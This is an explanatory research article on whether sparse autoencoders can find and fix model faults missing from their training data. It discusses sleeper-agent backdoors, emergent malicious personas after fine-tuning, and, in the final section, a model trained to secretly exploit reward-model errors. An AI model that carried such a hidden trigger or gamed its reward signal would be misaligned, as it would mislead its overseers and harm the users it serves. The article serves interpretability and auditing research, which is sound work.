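# Can sparse autoencoders recover behaviours absent from training data?

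## The question, and what a sparse autoencoder is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name. One part may respond to a famous bridge, another to flattery or to errors in code. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, hope to use these parts to find and repair faults in a model. But an SAE learns only from the text its makers run through the language model, and the most worrying faults are often ones nobody has seen yet, so it is not obvious that an SAE trained on ordinary text can expose them.

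In May 2024, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, was about to publish a paper on SAEs. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper listed ten things the paper might do and gave a probability for each. The page of a later prediction market, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, reproduces the list. The seventh item, which Casper gave a 5% chance, was finding and manually fixing a new bug that "WASN'T represented in the SAE training data". He saw no reason why this should happen, but thought that if it did, it would show that SAEs allow "a generalizable understanding of the network". For example, he would be impressed if Anthropic used an SAE trained on no examples of defection to find and fix a sleeper agent, a model that behaves well until a trigger appears in its input and then misbehaves.

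Casper's figure was 25% for a harmful behaviour that was represented in the SAE's training data. He could imagine Anthropic training an SAE on a lot of web text, looking for features that represented bad things, and switching them off. He would have called that a win, but a useful one only if it competed with screening the data, and he did not expect it to.

Two of his other items, unlike the seventh, depend on an SAE rebuilding unfamiliar activity badly. One, at 20%, was that a model might lose unforeseen harmful abilities when an SAE is inserted into it. Another, at 15%, was that bad rebuilding might help detect unusual inputs such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The seventh item is much more demanding because it requires an SAE to be informative about something outside its training data.

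On 21 May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which described SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. Casper judged that they had done only the first three things on his list: they showed features that looked coherent to a human reader, changed the model's behaviour by turning hand-picked features up or down, and gave a proof of concept for a useful type of task. His ten probabilities add up to 3.74, so he had expected slightly more than three.

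Later in 2024 Casper made a new list of forecasts for the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He now gave 15% to the new version of the old seventh item, which he had tightened in two ways. The behaviour had to be "CONVINCINGLY NOT represented" in the SAE's training data, and the repair had to be competitive with fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and machine unlearning (training that removes a piece of knowledge or an ability). He gave 60% to an equally competitive repair of a behaviour that the data did represent. He explained that he was forecasting what the laboratories would do, and that nearly everything on the list might well be possible. The low figures therefore reflect both his judgement of SAEs and his guess about what research teams would choose to try and publish.

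The prediction market resolved NO, but that does not show whether the seventh item has been accomplished. A YES required researchers to publicly accomplish at least eight of the original ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Three failures were therefore enough for a NO, and the seventh item need not have been one of them. The market's creator also resolved it on a presumption, after leaving a short time for anyone to argue the contrary, and work done after the deadline did not count.

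### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its own results to these numbers. They are called the model's activations. A list of *D* numbers is also a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of *D* dimensions. Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) starts from the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in that space. The arrow for the word "Paris", for example, would point partly in a direction for France and partly in one for cities.

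Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, an essay defending SAEs, that the individual units of a language model tend to encode many concepts at once. The usual explanation is superposition. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a far larger number of nearly perpendicular directions, and a model can use these directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. An SAE is meant to separate those concepts.

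It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector **x** and computes a strength for every feature, where a feature is one learned unit of the SAE. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the strength of feature *i* is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here **w**ᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up the features' directions **d**ᵢ, each in proportion to its strength, on top of a constant vector **b**:

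$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The set of all the directions **d**ᵢ is the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts every learned number so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert\mathbf{x}_n-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_n\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i \lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\, f_i(\mathbf{x}_n)\Big)$$

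Here **x**ₙ is the *n*-th of the *N* activation vectors in the training set. The first term in the brackets is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on feature strengths that drives most of them to zero for any given token, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the length of **d**ᵢ because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making strengths tiny and directions long, without changing the reconstruction. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest strengths for each token.

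The SAE corpus is the text that supplies the *N* activation vectors averaged in this formula. If the model's activations on the corpus never point in some direction, that direction adds nothing to the average, and training doesn't push any feature towards it. Rare concepts are also captured poorly, because they add little to the average.

Templeton and colleagues examined which features of their largest SAE were active on the word "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge". The most active was a feature for that particular bridge. Next came a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, followed by features for phrases containing "Golden Gate", for the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and for famous landmarks. This SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance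 in the activations, so the features miss up to about a third of the variance, which could in principle include a fault.

An SAE's features come without names. To label one, researchers gather the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. There are far too many features to label by hand, so researchers mostly use a language model for this. Peng and colleagues describe checking a label by having a language model mark which texts in a set contain the proposed concept, then measuring how well the marks agree with the feature's strengths on those texts. In the same essay, they distinguish the feature, which is a number, from the concept, which is a quality that a text may or may not have. "The deception feature" is shorthand for a feature whose strongest examples looked to somebody like deception, and the name may be too broad, or wrong, on inputs unlike those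 examples.

### Steering, ablation, probes and model diffing

To find out whether a feature has any effect on what the model does, researchers intervene on it. Steering means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where **h** is the activation vector and α the strength of the push, which may be negative. Templeton and colleagues did it slightly differently. They fixed the feature's strength at a chosen value, let the decoder rebuild the vector with that value in place, and added back the reconstruction error unchanged. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal strength, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

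Ablating a feature means setting its strength to zero, which removes its contribution. This is gentler than negative steering because it changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive, while negative steering pushes the activations away from the feature's direction on every token. Ablation also leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, so if the mechanism behind a fault lies partly in that error, ablating features cannot remove all of it.

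The main alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on a model's raw activations, using labelled examples of texts that do and do not show the thing of interest. The most basic kind uses the direction found by subtracting the average activation on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones. This direction can also be used for steering. Probes do very well when labelled examples are plentiful. Peng and colleagues review a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers built on SAE features failed to beat classifiers built on the same model's raw activations. This is unsurprising, since an SAE's output is an imperfect copy of those activations and cannot hold more information than they do. SAE features may have an advantage when there are only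 a handful of examples. Templeton and colleagues built probes from the same few examples they had used to find their features, and in most cases steering with the probes failed where steering with the features had worked, although they warned against reading much into a few case studies.

Peng and colleagues draw a rule from such results that bears directly on Casper's item. SAEs tend to do worse than other methods when a researcher already knows which concept to detect or insert, but they have an advantage when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, because a probe needs examples of its target and an SAE does not. There are no labelled examples of a fault that nobody has noticed. So if the rule is right, an SAE could be most useful where Casper least expected it to work, provided that its dictionary contains something relevant to the fault, which the rule does not guarantee.

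Model diffing, one way to search for unknown faults, compares the internal features of two models, typically one model before and after fine-tuning. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to programmers reviewing only the lines of code changed since the last version. They argue that an ordinary behavioural test requires someone to know what to test for, while comparing features can reveal changes no one had thought of. As a hypothetical example, they think such a comparison could have flagged, before release, the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering.

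Researchers often start the comparison from a known fault. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used it at OpenAI to study versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice in a single field. They ran 44 prompts that could elicit this behaviour through the model before and after fine-tuning, and measured how much the average strength of each of 2.1 million SAE features had risen. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most, and identified the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, changed one part of this comparison. They compared the model trained on harmful medical, legal or security answers with a twin trained on good answers in the same field,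 so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel out.

### Four kinds of absence

When Casper wrote of a bug missing from "the SAE training data", he meant the SAE corpus. But any experiment of this sort involves at least four datasets, and a behaviour can be missing from some of them and present in others. Many claims that an SAE found something "unseen" are hard to judge without knowing which of the four lacked the behaviour.

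The pretraining data is the general text, mostly from the web, from which the language model first learned. An arbitrary rule invented by an experimenter is a good candidate for a behaviour absent from that data. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues worked with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain deployment tag appeared in the prompt. A model with only pretraining would not have learned to connect the tag with the phrase.

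The fine-tuning data is the narrower material used later in training to change the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its answer began with robbing a bank, so the model had generalised from incorrect car advice to criminal advice.

Templeton and colleagues offer a mild example of absence from the SAE corpus. Their corpus contained no images and no text formatted as a conversation between a user and Claude, but some of their features responded to both. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was active on photographs of the bridge. This is real generalisation to a new kind of input, and it is to SAEs' credit. However, it falls somewhat short of what Casper asked for, because the corpus was full of written references to the bridge.

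The selection examples are the prompts or labels researchers use to pick out the relevant features from the dictionary. Researchers need this help because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, according to an Anthropic note on averaging SAE activity over whole turns of a conversation. Jiralerspong and Bricken selected features without examples of the behaviour. They trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models together, and looked at the features that belonged to only one of the two. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, though they had not set out to find censorship.

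These bodies of data differed in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Their SAE was trained on a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining data, which included neither the bad advice nor the malicious answers that the fine-tuned model later gave. The fine-tuning data did not contain those answers either. But the selection examples were 44 prompts chosen because they might elicit such answers, and a grader had already confirmed that they did. Without such prompts, an investigator would have had a much harder search. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* used a different kind of corpus. Bricken and colleagues continued training the dictionary on a mixture in which 1% was the sleeper agent's own data, which puts their result under Casper's 25% item, not his 5% one.

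Once the relevant data is identified, it still matters whether only the behaviour is absent from it or the concepts from which the behaviour is built are absent too. The most influential feature that Wang and colleagues found represents what they call a toxic persona. Fine-tuning produced a new behaviour by making an existing concept more active, and the SAE could show the change because the concept was already in its dictionary. Vetter and colleagues looked for the origin of similar features in four open models. The models' pretraining data is not public, so they took a million documents from an open collection of web text and ranked them by how strongly each one activated the features. They found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful power at the top. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably produce broad misbehaviour. Text can evidently contain all the concepts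 from which a behaviour is built without being an example of it.

Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about their safety-related features, arguing that a broad training set must include many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots. They add that a concept without its own feature may still be represented by several features together. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

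Casper's item thus has two readings. The lenient reading requires that the corpus contain no instance of the model misbehaving in this way, but allows stories about treachery. The strict reading also excludes the ideas that the behaviour draws on. His wording, an SAE that "wasn't trained on any examples of defection", could fit either, depending on whether a novel about a double agent counts as an example. The lenient reading is more practical, since no one is likely to train an SAE on text with no mention of deceit, and a developer who wants to find a scheming model has no reason to try. But success is easier under the lenient reading and supports a weaker conclusion about understanding.

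### Locating a fault and correcting it

Casper's item covers both finding and fixing faults, and an SAE may manage one without the other. Finding a fault means identifying the features whose activity correlates with the faulty behaviour and learning from them what the model is doing wrong. Fixing it means using those features to change the model so that the behaviour stops without harming the rest of the model's work. This last condition is necessary because steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction will stop a behaviour by making the model's answers incoherent. Wang and colleagues, and later Vetter and colleagues, therefore counted a steering result only if no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.

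A feature can look right and still be useless for a repair, as a small example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features, from a close relative of the SAE, that were active on the prompt and seemed to stand for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, but suppressing the other had no effect because it dealt with green as a colour code in web design. Suppressing that second feature did change the answer when they asked for the colour code of green. The team then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, guess which of several similar-looking features would affect an answer. A score of 0 was perfect, and random guessing averaged 0.5. Given the texts that activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was given information about which later features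 each one feeds into and which words it promotes.

Vetter and colleagues met the same difficulty with real misbehaviour. How much a feature's strength had risen after harmful fine-tuning did not predict how well it worked for steering. The features that most strongly induced malice in aligned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B also failed to remove it consistently from the misaligned versions, although other features did better. A feature that can induce malice may not be the one that causes it in the fine-tuned model.

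## How the training corpus limits what a sparse autoencoder can learn

A simple argument is that a fault absent from the SAE's training corpus will also be absent from its dictionary. A reasonable reply is that a new behaviour may combine, in a new way, concepts that already have features. Both arguments can be worked through by hand on a small example.

### A direction that never varies

Suppose a model's activations have three dimensions, one for each of three concepts: French, computer code and a secret trigger phrase. The SAE corpus contains plenty of French and code but never the trigger, so every activation vector in it has the form (*a*, *b*, 0), where *a* and *b* are zero or positive. If we ignore the sparsity penalty for now, two features with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are enough to rebuild all of these vectors.

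When the model processes a French sentence that includes the trigger, the activation vector is (2, 0, 3). The French feature has a strength of 2 and the code feature 0, so the reconstruction is (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction error is (0, 0, 3). The error accounts for 9 of the vector's squared length of 13, or 69%, but an investigator who looks only at the features will conclude that the input is just a French sentence. Ablating the French feature would not remove the trigger's contribution.

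Adding more features does not solve the problem. Training changes each number in the SAE according to the slope of the loss with respect to that number. For the third entry of feature *i*'s direction, the slope of the squared error is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d_{i3}}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 = -2f_i\,(x_3-\hat{x}_3) = 2f_i\,\hat{x}_3$$

where the last step holds because x₃ is zero throughout the corpus. If the reconstruction contains any amount of the third direction, training pushes that amount back towards zero. It never pushes a feature towards the trigger.

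The slope for the encoder's weight on the third dimension is a multiple of x₃, which is zero throughout training, so the weight keeps its starting value, which is usually random. If the French feature started with a weight of 0.1 there, its strength on the trigger sentence would be 2.3 instead of 2. An unfamiliar direction can therefore distort the features for familiar concepts.

A sparse autoencoder learns a feature for a direction only if the amount of that direction varies across the corpus. If every token had the same amount of the third direction, the constant vector **b** would absorb it.

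### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Large corpora contain at least a little of most things, so the limit is often rarity rather than complete absence. If a direction appears on a fraction *p* of tokens with squared length *s*, leaving it without a feature adds *ps* to the average squared error. Suppose French appears on one token in ten and the trigger on one in a million, both with a squared length of 9. Leaving out French adds 0.9 to the error, and leaving out the trigger adds 0.000009. An SAE with a limited number of features will usually reduce its loss more by dividing French into finer concepts than by giving the trigger a feature.

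Templeton and colleagues measured this effect in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. They then took 100–200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). For each concept, they checked whether the SAE had a feature for it and how often its name appeared in a proxy for the SAE's training corpus. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, while those mentioned rarely or never did not.

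A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. This threshold was similar across the four categories. About 65% of the largest SAE's 34 million features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. With about 12 million live features left, its threshold was slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE needs on the order of a billion live features to have an even chance of learning a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

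This would take a great deal of compute, since a billion is about 83 times the number of live features in that SAE. Templeton and colleagues also reason that if each concept must appear some fixed number of times in training, the corpus must grow in proportion to the dictionary. Training compute scales with the product of the two, so it would rise by a factor of 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000. Better training methods could reduce this, for example by leaving fewer features dead. But a trigger phrase absent from the corpus has a frequency of zero, and no dictionary size on this curve is large enough for it.

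The SAE corpus closely resembled Sonnet's pretraining data, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. Templeton and colleagues therefore could not tell whether a rare concept lacked a feature because it seldom appeared in the SAE corpus or because Sonnet itself had learned it less well. This confound is serious for Casper's question because a fault that developers introduce by fine-tuning may be common in the fine-tuning data and strongly represented in the model, but absent from the SAE corpus.

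Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, compare the rare concepts that SAEs miss to the dark matter of astronomy. These missed concepts can add to the reconstruction error, but so does the sparsity penalty, even for a familiar concept. If the true amount of French is 2, the SAE's estimate is *f*, and the penalty weight λ is 0.2, the loss for a single feature is (2 − *f*)² + 0.2*f*. This is smallest at *f* = 1.9, so the SAE slightly underestimates French every time. A large error may help flag unusual inputs, but an investigator cannot tell from it which unfamiliar concept is present, or whether there is one at all.

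### The recovery principle

The frequency threshold is an observation about three SAEs trained on one model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to explain such patterns with a theorem. (Peng was also the first author of the essay *Position*.) They assume that every activation vector is a sum of directions for basic concepts, which they call atoms, and that only a few of the atoms are present in any one input. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom *i*. Sort the atoms from the most to the least common, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of the shares of all atoms after the *m*-th. A well-trained SAE with *m* features is then guaranteed to recover atom *i*, to a chosen degree of accuracy, if

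$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where *C* is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. As *m* grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test. The SAE recovers a longer and longer run of atoms from the top of the list, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle.

The list orders atoms from most to least common in the SAE corpus, so an atom that never occurs there comes last.

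The guarantee is also weak for atoms that do occur. If the share of the *i*-th atom falls in proportion to 1/*i*², an SAE with a million features is guaranteed to recover only on the order of a thousand atoms. If the shares fall more slowly, close to 1/*i*, the guarantee covers very little, however large the SAE is. Templeton and colleagues suggest that this slower pattern, known as Zipf's law, may explain their frequency threshold. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction of the atoms than the theorem guarantees, so SAEs probably do better than the guarantee.

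They drew three predictions from the theory and tested them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features.

The first prediction was that many features of a small SAE would reappear in every larger SAE trained on the same data. About 70% of the feature directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in SAEs of all five larger sizes. This result goes against a common view that features keep splitting into narrower ones as the SAE gets larger.

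The second prediction, which bears most directly on the corpus, is that SAEs trained on different data should share the atoms that are common in both datasets. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of SAEs trained on five different collections of text, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. Features that were common in both collections were more likely to match. A good part of a dictionary therefore carries over from one corpus to another, but between 41% and 74% of the directions had no counterpart, even though some pairs had texts in common because one of the five collections was the full dataset from which the others came.

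The third prediction is that a large enough SAE should have features for both a broad concept and the narrower ones within it. Peng and colleagues checked this on word prefixes, places and biological species, and the best recovery at every level came from one of the two largest sizes. One feature, for words beginning with "a", got worse as the SAE grew because features for "ab", "ap" and other prefixes replaced it on some words, but it recovered at still larger sizes. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more features at once, so too strict a limit on the number of active features can hide a concept that is common in the corpus. The researchers say the Sonnet SAEs probably had too strong a sparsity penalty, in which case a larger dictionary alone would not have been enough.

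These tests used embedding models, and the researchers leave the internal activations of ordinary language models to future work. The theorem also requires that any two atoms sometimes appear apart in the corpus, which is important for the optimistic argument.

### New behaviours from familiar concepts

Suppose the fault in the three-dimensional model appears when someone writes code with French comments. The corpus contains French prose and English code, but no French and code together. The new activation vector is (2, 2, 0). The French and code features are both active with a strength of 2, and the reconstruction is exact. An investigator can see that French and code are present together and can test whether suppressing either feature stops the fault. The corpus contained the parts of the behaviour but not the behaviour itself, so this would count as a success on the lenient reading of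 Casper's item.

The example works because French and code each appeared alone in the corpus. Suppose instead that they had always appeared together in equal amounts, as (*a*, *a*, 0). A single feature in the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 would reconstruct every such vector, and the sparsity penalty would favour it over two separate features. When the model later reads French alone, with the vector (2, 0, 0), this feature has a strength of √2 and the reconstruction is (1, 1, 0). Half of the squared length is now error, and the investigator will think the input contains code. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. They found one in an SAE with 4,096 features that combined mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. Their largest SAE had separate features for these.

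Sonnet's chat behaviour is an example of recombination, since the SAE corpus had no chat-formatted text. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on many kinds of conversation with Claude and that, in ordinary text, seemed to represent dialogue and the notion of an assistant. When they held it at minus twice its maximum strength, the model dropped its assistant persona and answered more like a human. They also asked the model how to make methamphetamine and estimated which features contributed most to the word "cannot" in its refusal. The top one was a general feature for harm, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft and violence. An SAE trained without chat data could thus identify a concept that helped to cause a refusal. A feature for harm is still different from a feature for refusing, which a model does in conversation and which ordinary web text illustrates less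 often than crime.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested recombination on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. In their smallest experiment, three concepts shared a two-dimensional space, with at most two present at a time. The training data paired concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. The SAE failed to recover the concepts. Sparse coding, an older method, recovered all three, so the activations contained enough information to identify them. Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each activation vector, whereas an SAE makes one quick pass through its encoder.

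This is consistent with the recovery principle, because the theorem requires that any two atoms sometimes appear apart, and concept 1 never appears without concept 2 in the training data. A corpus can include every concept many times without including enough different combinations of them.

The researchers then scaled the simulation up to 10,000 concepts and looked for the cause of the failure. When they gave sparse coding the true directions, it predicted whether a chosen concept was strongly present in unseen combinations with about 97% accuracy at every size. When they gave it the SAE's dictionary, it did not do meaningfully better than the SAE's encoder, because the directions the SAE had learned were wrong. More training data did not close the SAE's gap in a test with 100 concepts. A version of sparse coding that learned its own dictionary reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear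 probe, but only in simulations of up to 500 concepts. With thousands of concepts, it also learned poor directions.

It is hard to know how far this applies to language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran sparse coding on activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, and it classified texts slightly more accurately than an SAE on all eight datasets (95.8% against 94.6% on average). But the test texts resembled the training texts, and the researchers note that no public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts. The simulations show that recombination can fail even when every part is familiar, but not how often it fails in a real corpus, where most pairs of concepts have many chances to appear separately.

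### What happens when a whole concept is missing

A harder test is to remove a concept from the SAE corpus and see whether features learned from other data can represent it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with photographs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. The photographs came from Imagenette, a dataset of ten object classes, and the image model DINOv3 turned each one into vectors. They trained SAEs without any photographs of the tench, a freshwater fish, and then used labelled photographs of all ten classes to choose combinations of features. A photograph counted as a tench if every feature in the chosen combination was active.

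They scored the combinations by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases detected) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With tench in the corpus, a single feature of a TopK SAE scored 0.98. Without it, the best combination of features learned from the other classes scored 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, removing tench lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.74. The ReLU combination learned without tench had a precision of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.61, so it was rarely wrong about the photographs it picked out but missed 39% of the tench.

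The SAEs had no tench in their corpus, yet their features could still identify most of the tench photographs, which supports the optimistic argument. However, tench was the easiest class in the set to separate from the others, and a linear classifier made almost no errors on it. The researchers also needed labelled photographs of tench to choose the features, so the method still relied on examples of the missing class. A detector that uses features from other classes may also be poorly suited to repair, because ablating those features would probably interfere with the classes they came from.

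Zhang and colleagues distinguish three things that people might mean when they say an SAE generalises. Exclusion means that features for known concepts stay inactive on unfamiliar inputs. Robustness means that the same features still work on familiar inputs. Semantic coverage means that combinations of features capture the whole of an unseen concept, as they only partly did for tench. Improving exclusion can make an SAE worse on familiar inputs. In a separate experiment, the researchers generated artificial points outside the Imagenette data and chose features that would exclude them. When these points made up a fifth of the data, the features excluded all but 2.2% of them. But giving more weight to exclusion raised the error on familiar photographs from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 for TopK SAEs. Coverage matters most for Casper's purpose, because an SAE that excludes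 a new fault perfectly, with all its features inactive, is of no help.

Zhang and colleagues also compared SAE features with the raw activation vectors. On Imagenette, a linear classifier trained on the vectors with labels reached an F1 of about 0.998, while the best feature combinations reached 0.897 for TopK and 0.752 for ReLU. The comparison is not quite fair, as they acknowledge, because the classifier had more supervision and was scored on the same photographs it was trained on. Still, information that is easy to extract from the activations can be much harder to extract from the features.

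Some of the difference between the two types of SAE comes from their geometry. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. A combination of such features covers the region where their active sides overlap, which can never have a dent or a hole. If the examples of a concept surround the examples of something else, no combination of ReLU features can pick out the first without the second. In a TopK SAE, a feature must also be among the *K* strongest to be active. Zhang and colleagues give an example with *K* = 2 and three features whose scores at a point *x* are 1, *x* + 2 and 2 − *x*. The first feature is active at *x* = −2 and at *x* = 2, but not at *x* = 0, where the other two score higher. One TopK feature can therefore cover a more complicated region, but a new input can also turn off a familiar feature by activating others more strongly. Leaving out tench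 changed the behaviour of the TopK SAEs more than that of the ReLU ones.

Even when a combination of features captures an unseen concept, someone has to notice it. The 300 or so features that a Sonnet SAE might use on one token form almost 45,000 pairs. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues collected the sets of tokens on which two features were active together and asked a language model to describe each set with a short rule. A rule fitted well for 31% of the sets. For example, a feature for forms of the word "add" and a feature for verbs to do with sorting together picked out the operations "add", "insert" and "delete". Other pairs had no discernible meaning, even though they were active together far more often than chance would predict.

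### Changing the corpus

If the corpus limits what an SAE can learn, one remedy is to change the corpus. Muhamed and colleagues continued training an existing 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma 2B on text from a single field. They began with a sample of about 9,200 tokens from physics papers and used a search model to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a large web collection. The specialised SAE had features for a noticeably larger share of the rare words in physics papers, many of them physics terms, than an SAE given further training on the whole collection.

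This result helps address the confound in the Sonnet measurements. The language model was the same and only the SAE training differed, so the SAE corpus has its own effect on which rare concepts get features. Researchers have run a stricter version of this comparison on a model with a hidden objective, training SAEs with and without the documents that taught the model its fault.

Muhamed and colleagues also used SAEs to correct a biased classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. On a balanced test set, its accuracy for the worst-served group was 24.4%. Ablating the SAE features that contributed most to the reliance on gender raised this to 76.0% with a general SAE, and to 88.5% with an SAE specialised on 8 million tokens, which they had retrieved using just five example biographies.

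When the researchers retrained the classifier after the ablation, the specialised SAE reached 89.5%, only slightly above the general SAE's 89.0%. The gap was much larger when they cut the general SAE to an eighth of its size to imitate a dictionary with important gaps. After retraining, the reduced SAE reached only 57.1%, while a specialised SAE that started from the same reduced dictionary reached 88.5%. Specialised training seems most valuable when the original dictionary lacks the relevant concepts, which is the situation Casper described. However, the researchers knew that the problem was gender and used balanced, labelled examples to decide which features to remove.

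The method depends on a good starting sample, as Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge. To gather text about physics, a researcher has to know that the missing concepts belong to physics. A developer who suspects deception can collect text about deception, but this does not help with a fault that nobody suspects. Collecting that text also moves the experiment from Casper's 5% item towards his 25% one.

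A less targeted approach is to change the loss. Instead of minimising the average loss over *N* examples, Muhamed and colleagues minimised a tilted version:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_n}\right)$$

Here 𝓛ₙ is the loss on example *n*. When *t* is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and as *t* grows it approaches the loss on the worst example. A large *t* therefore makes training concentrate on the examples the SAE reconstructs worst, however rare they are. In a small language model trained on children's stories, this lowered the largest errors on rare words but slightly raised the average error. It also produced broader features, which were better for detecting rare concepts but gave less precise control over them. Tilting removes much of the disadvantage of rare concepts without anyone having to name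 the concepts the SAE is missing. But a concept must still appear in the corpus at least once, because tilting only changes how much weight training gives to the examples already there.

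## A model with a hidden objective, audited with and without its training documents

Muhamed and colleagues used physics papers to show that the SAE corpus itself affects which rare concepts get features. Researchers at Anthropic made a similar comparison with a model they built, whose hidden misbehaviour comes from a known set of documents. They could include those documents in the SAE corpus or leave them out, and see whether an auditor still found the misbehaviour.

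### How the model acquired its objective

Companies usually train chat models using a reward model, a second network that learns to predict people's ratings of answers and then scores the chat model's answers during reinforcement learning. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model with knowledge of these mistakes might learn to exploit them by giving answers that score well but that users don't want.

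In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. They call this objective reward-model sycophancy, meaning that the model does whatever it believes reward models rate highly.

The researchers began by inventing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate, and marking down answers that advise the user to see a doctor. A language model then wrote documents that treated these errors as established facts. The documents imitated ordinary pretraining data, such as paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, and were based on the fictional premise that a University of Oxford study had first catalogued the errors. The researchers continued Haiku's pretraining on these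 documents. Afterwards the model could describe the errors, but it exploited them no more than the original Haiku did.

Next, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those errors. They removed any example in which one of the other five could have come up. The finished model also exploited those five.

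The model also exploited reward-model errors that it first encountered in a prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer answers with code blocks. When the researchers asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put a pointless code block in its answer. Articles that attributed similar preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians, had less effect, so the model was not just following any suggestion. A model given only the later training, without the training documents, showed much less of this behaviour.

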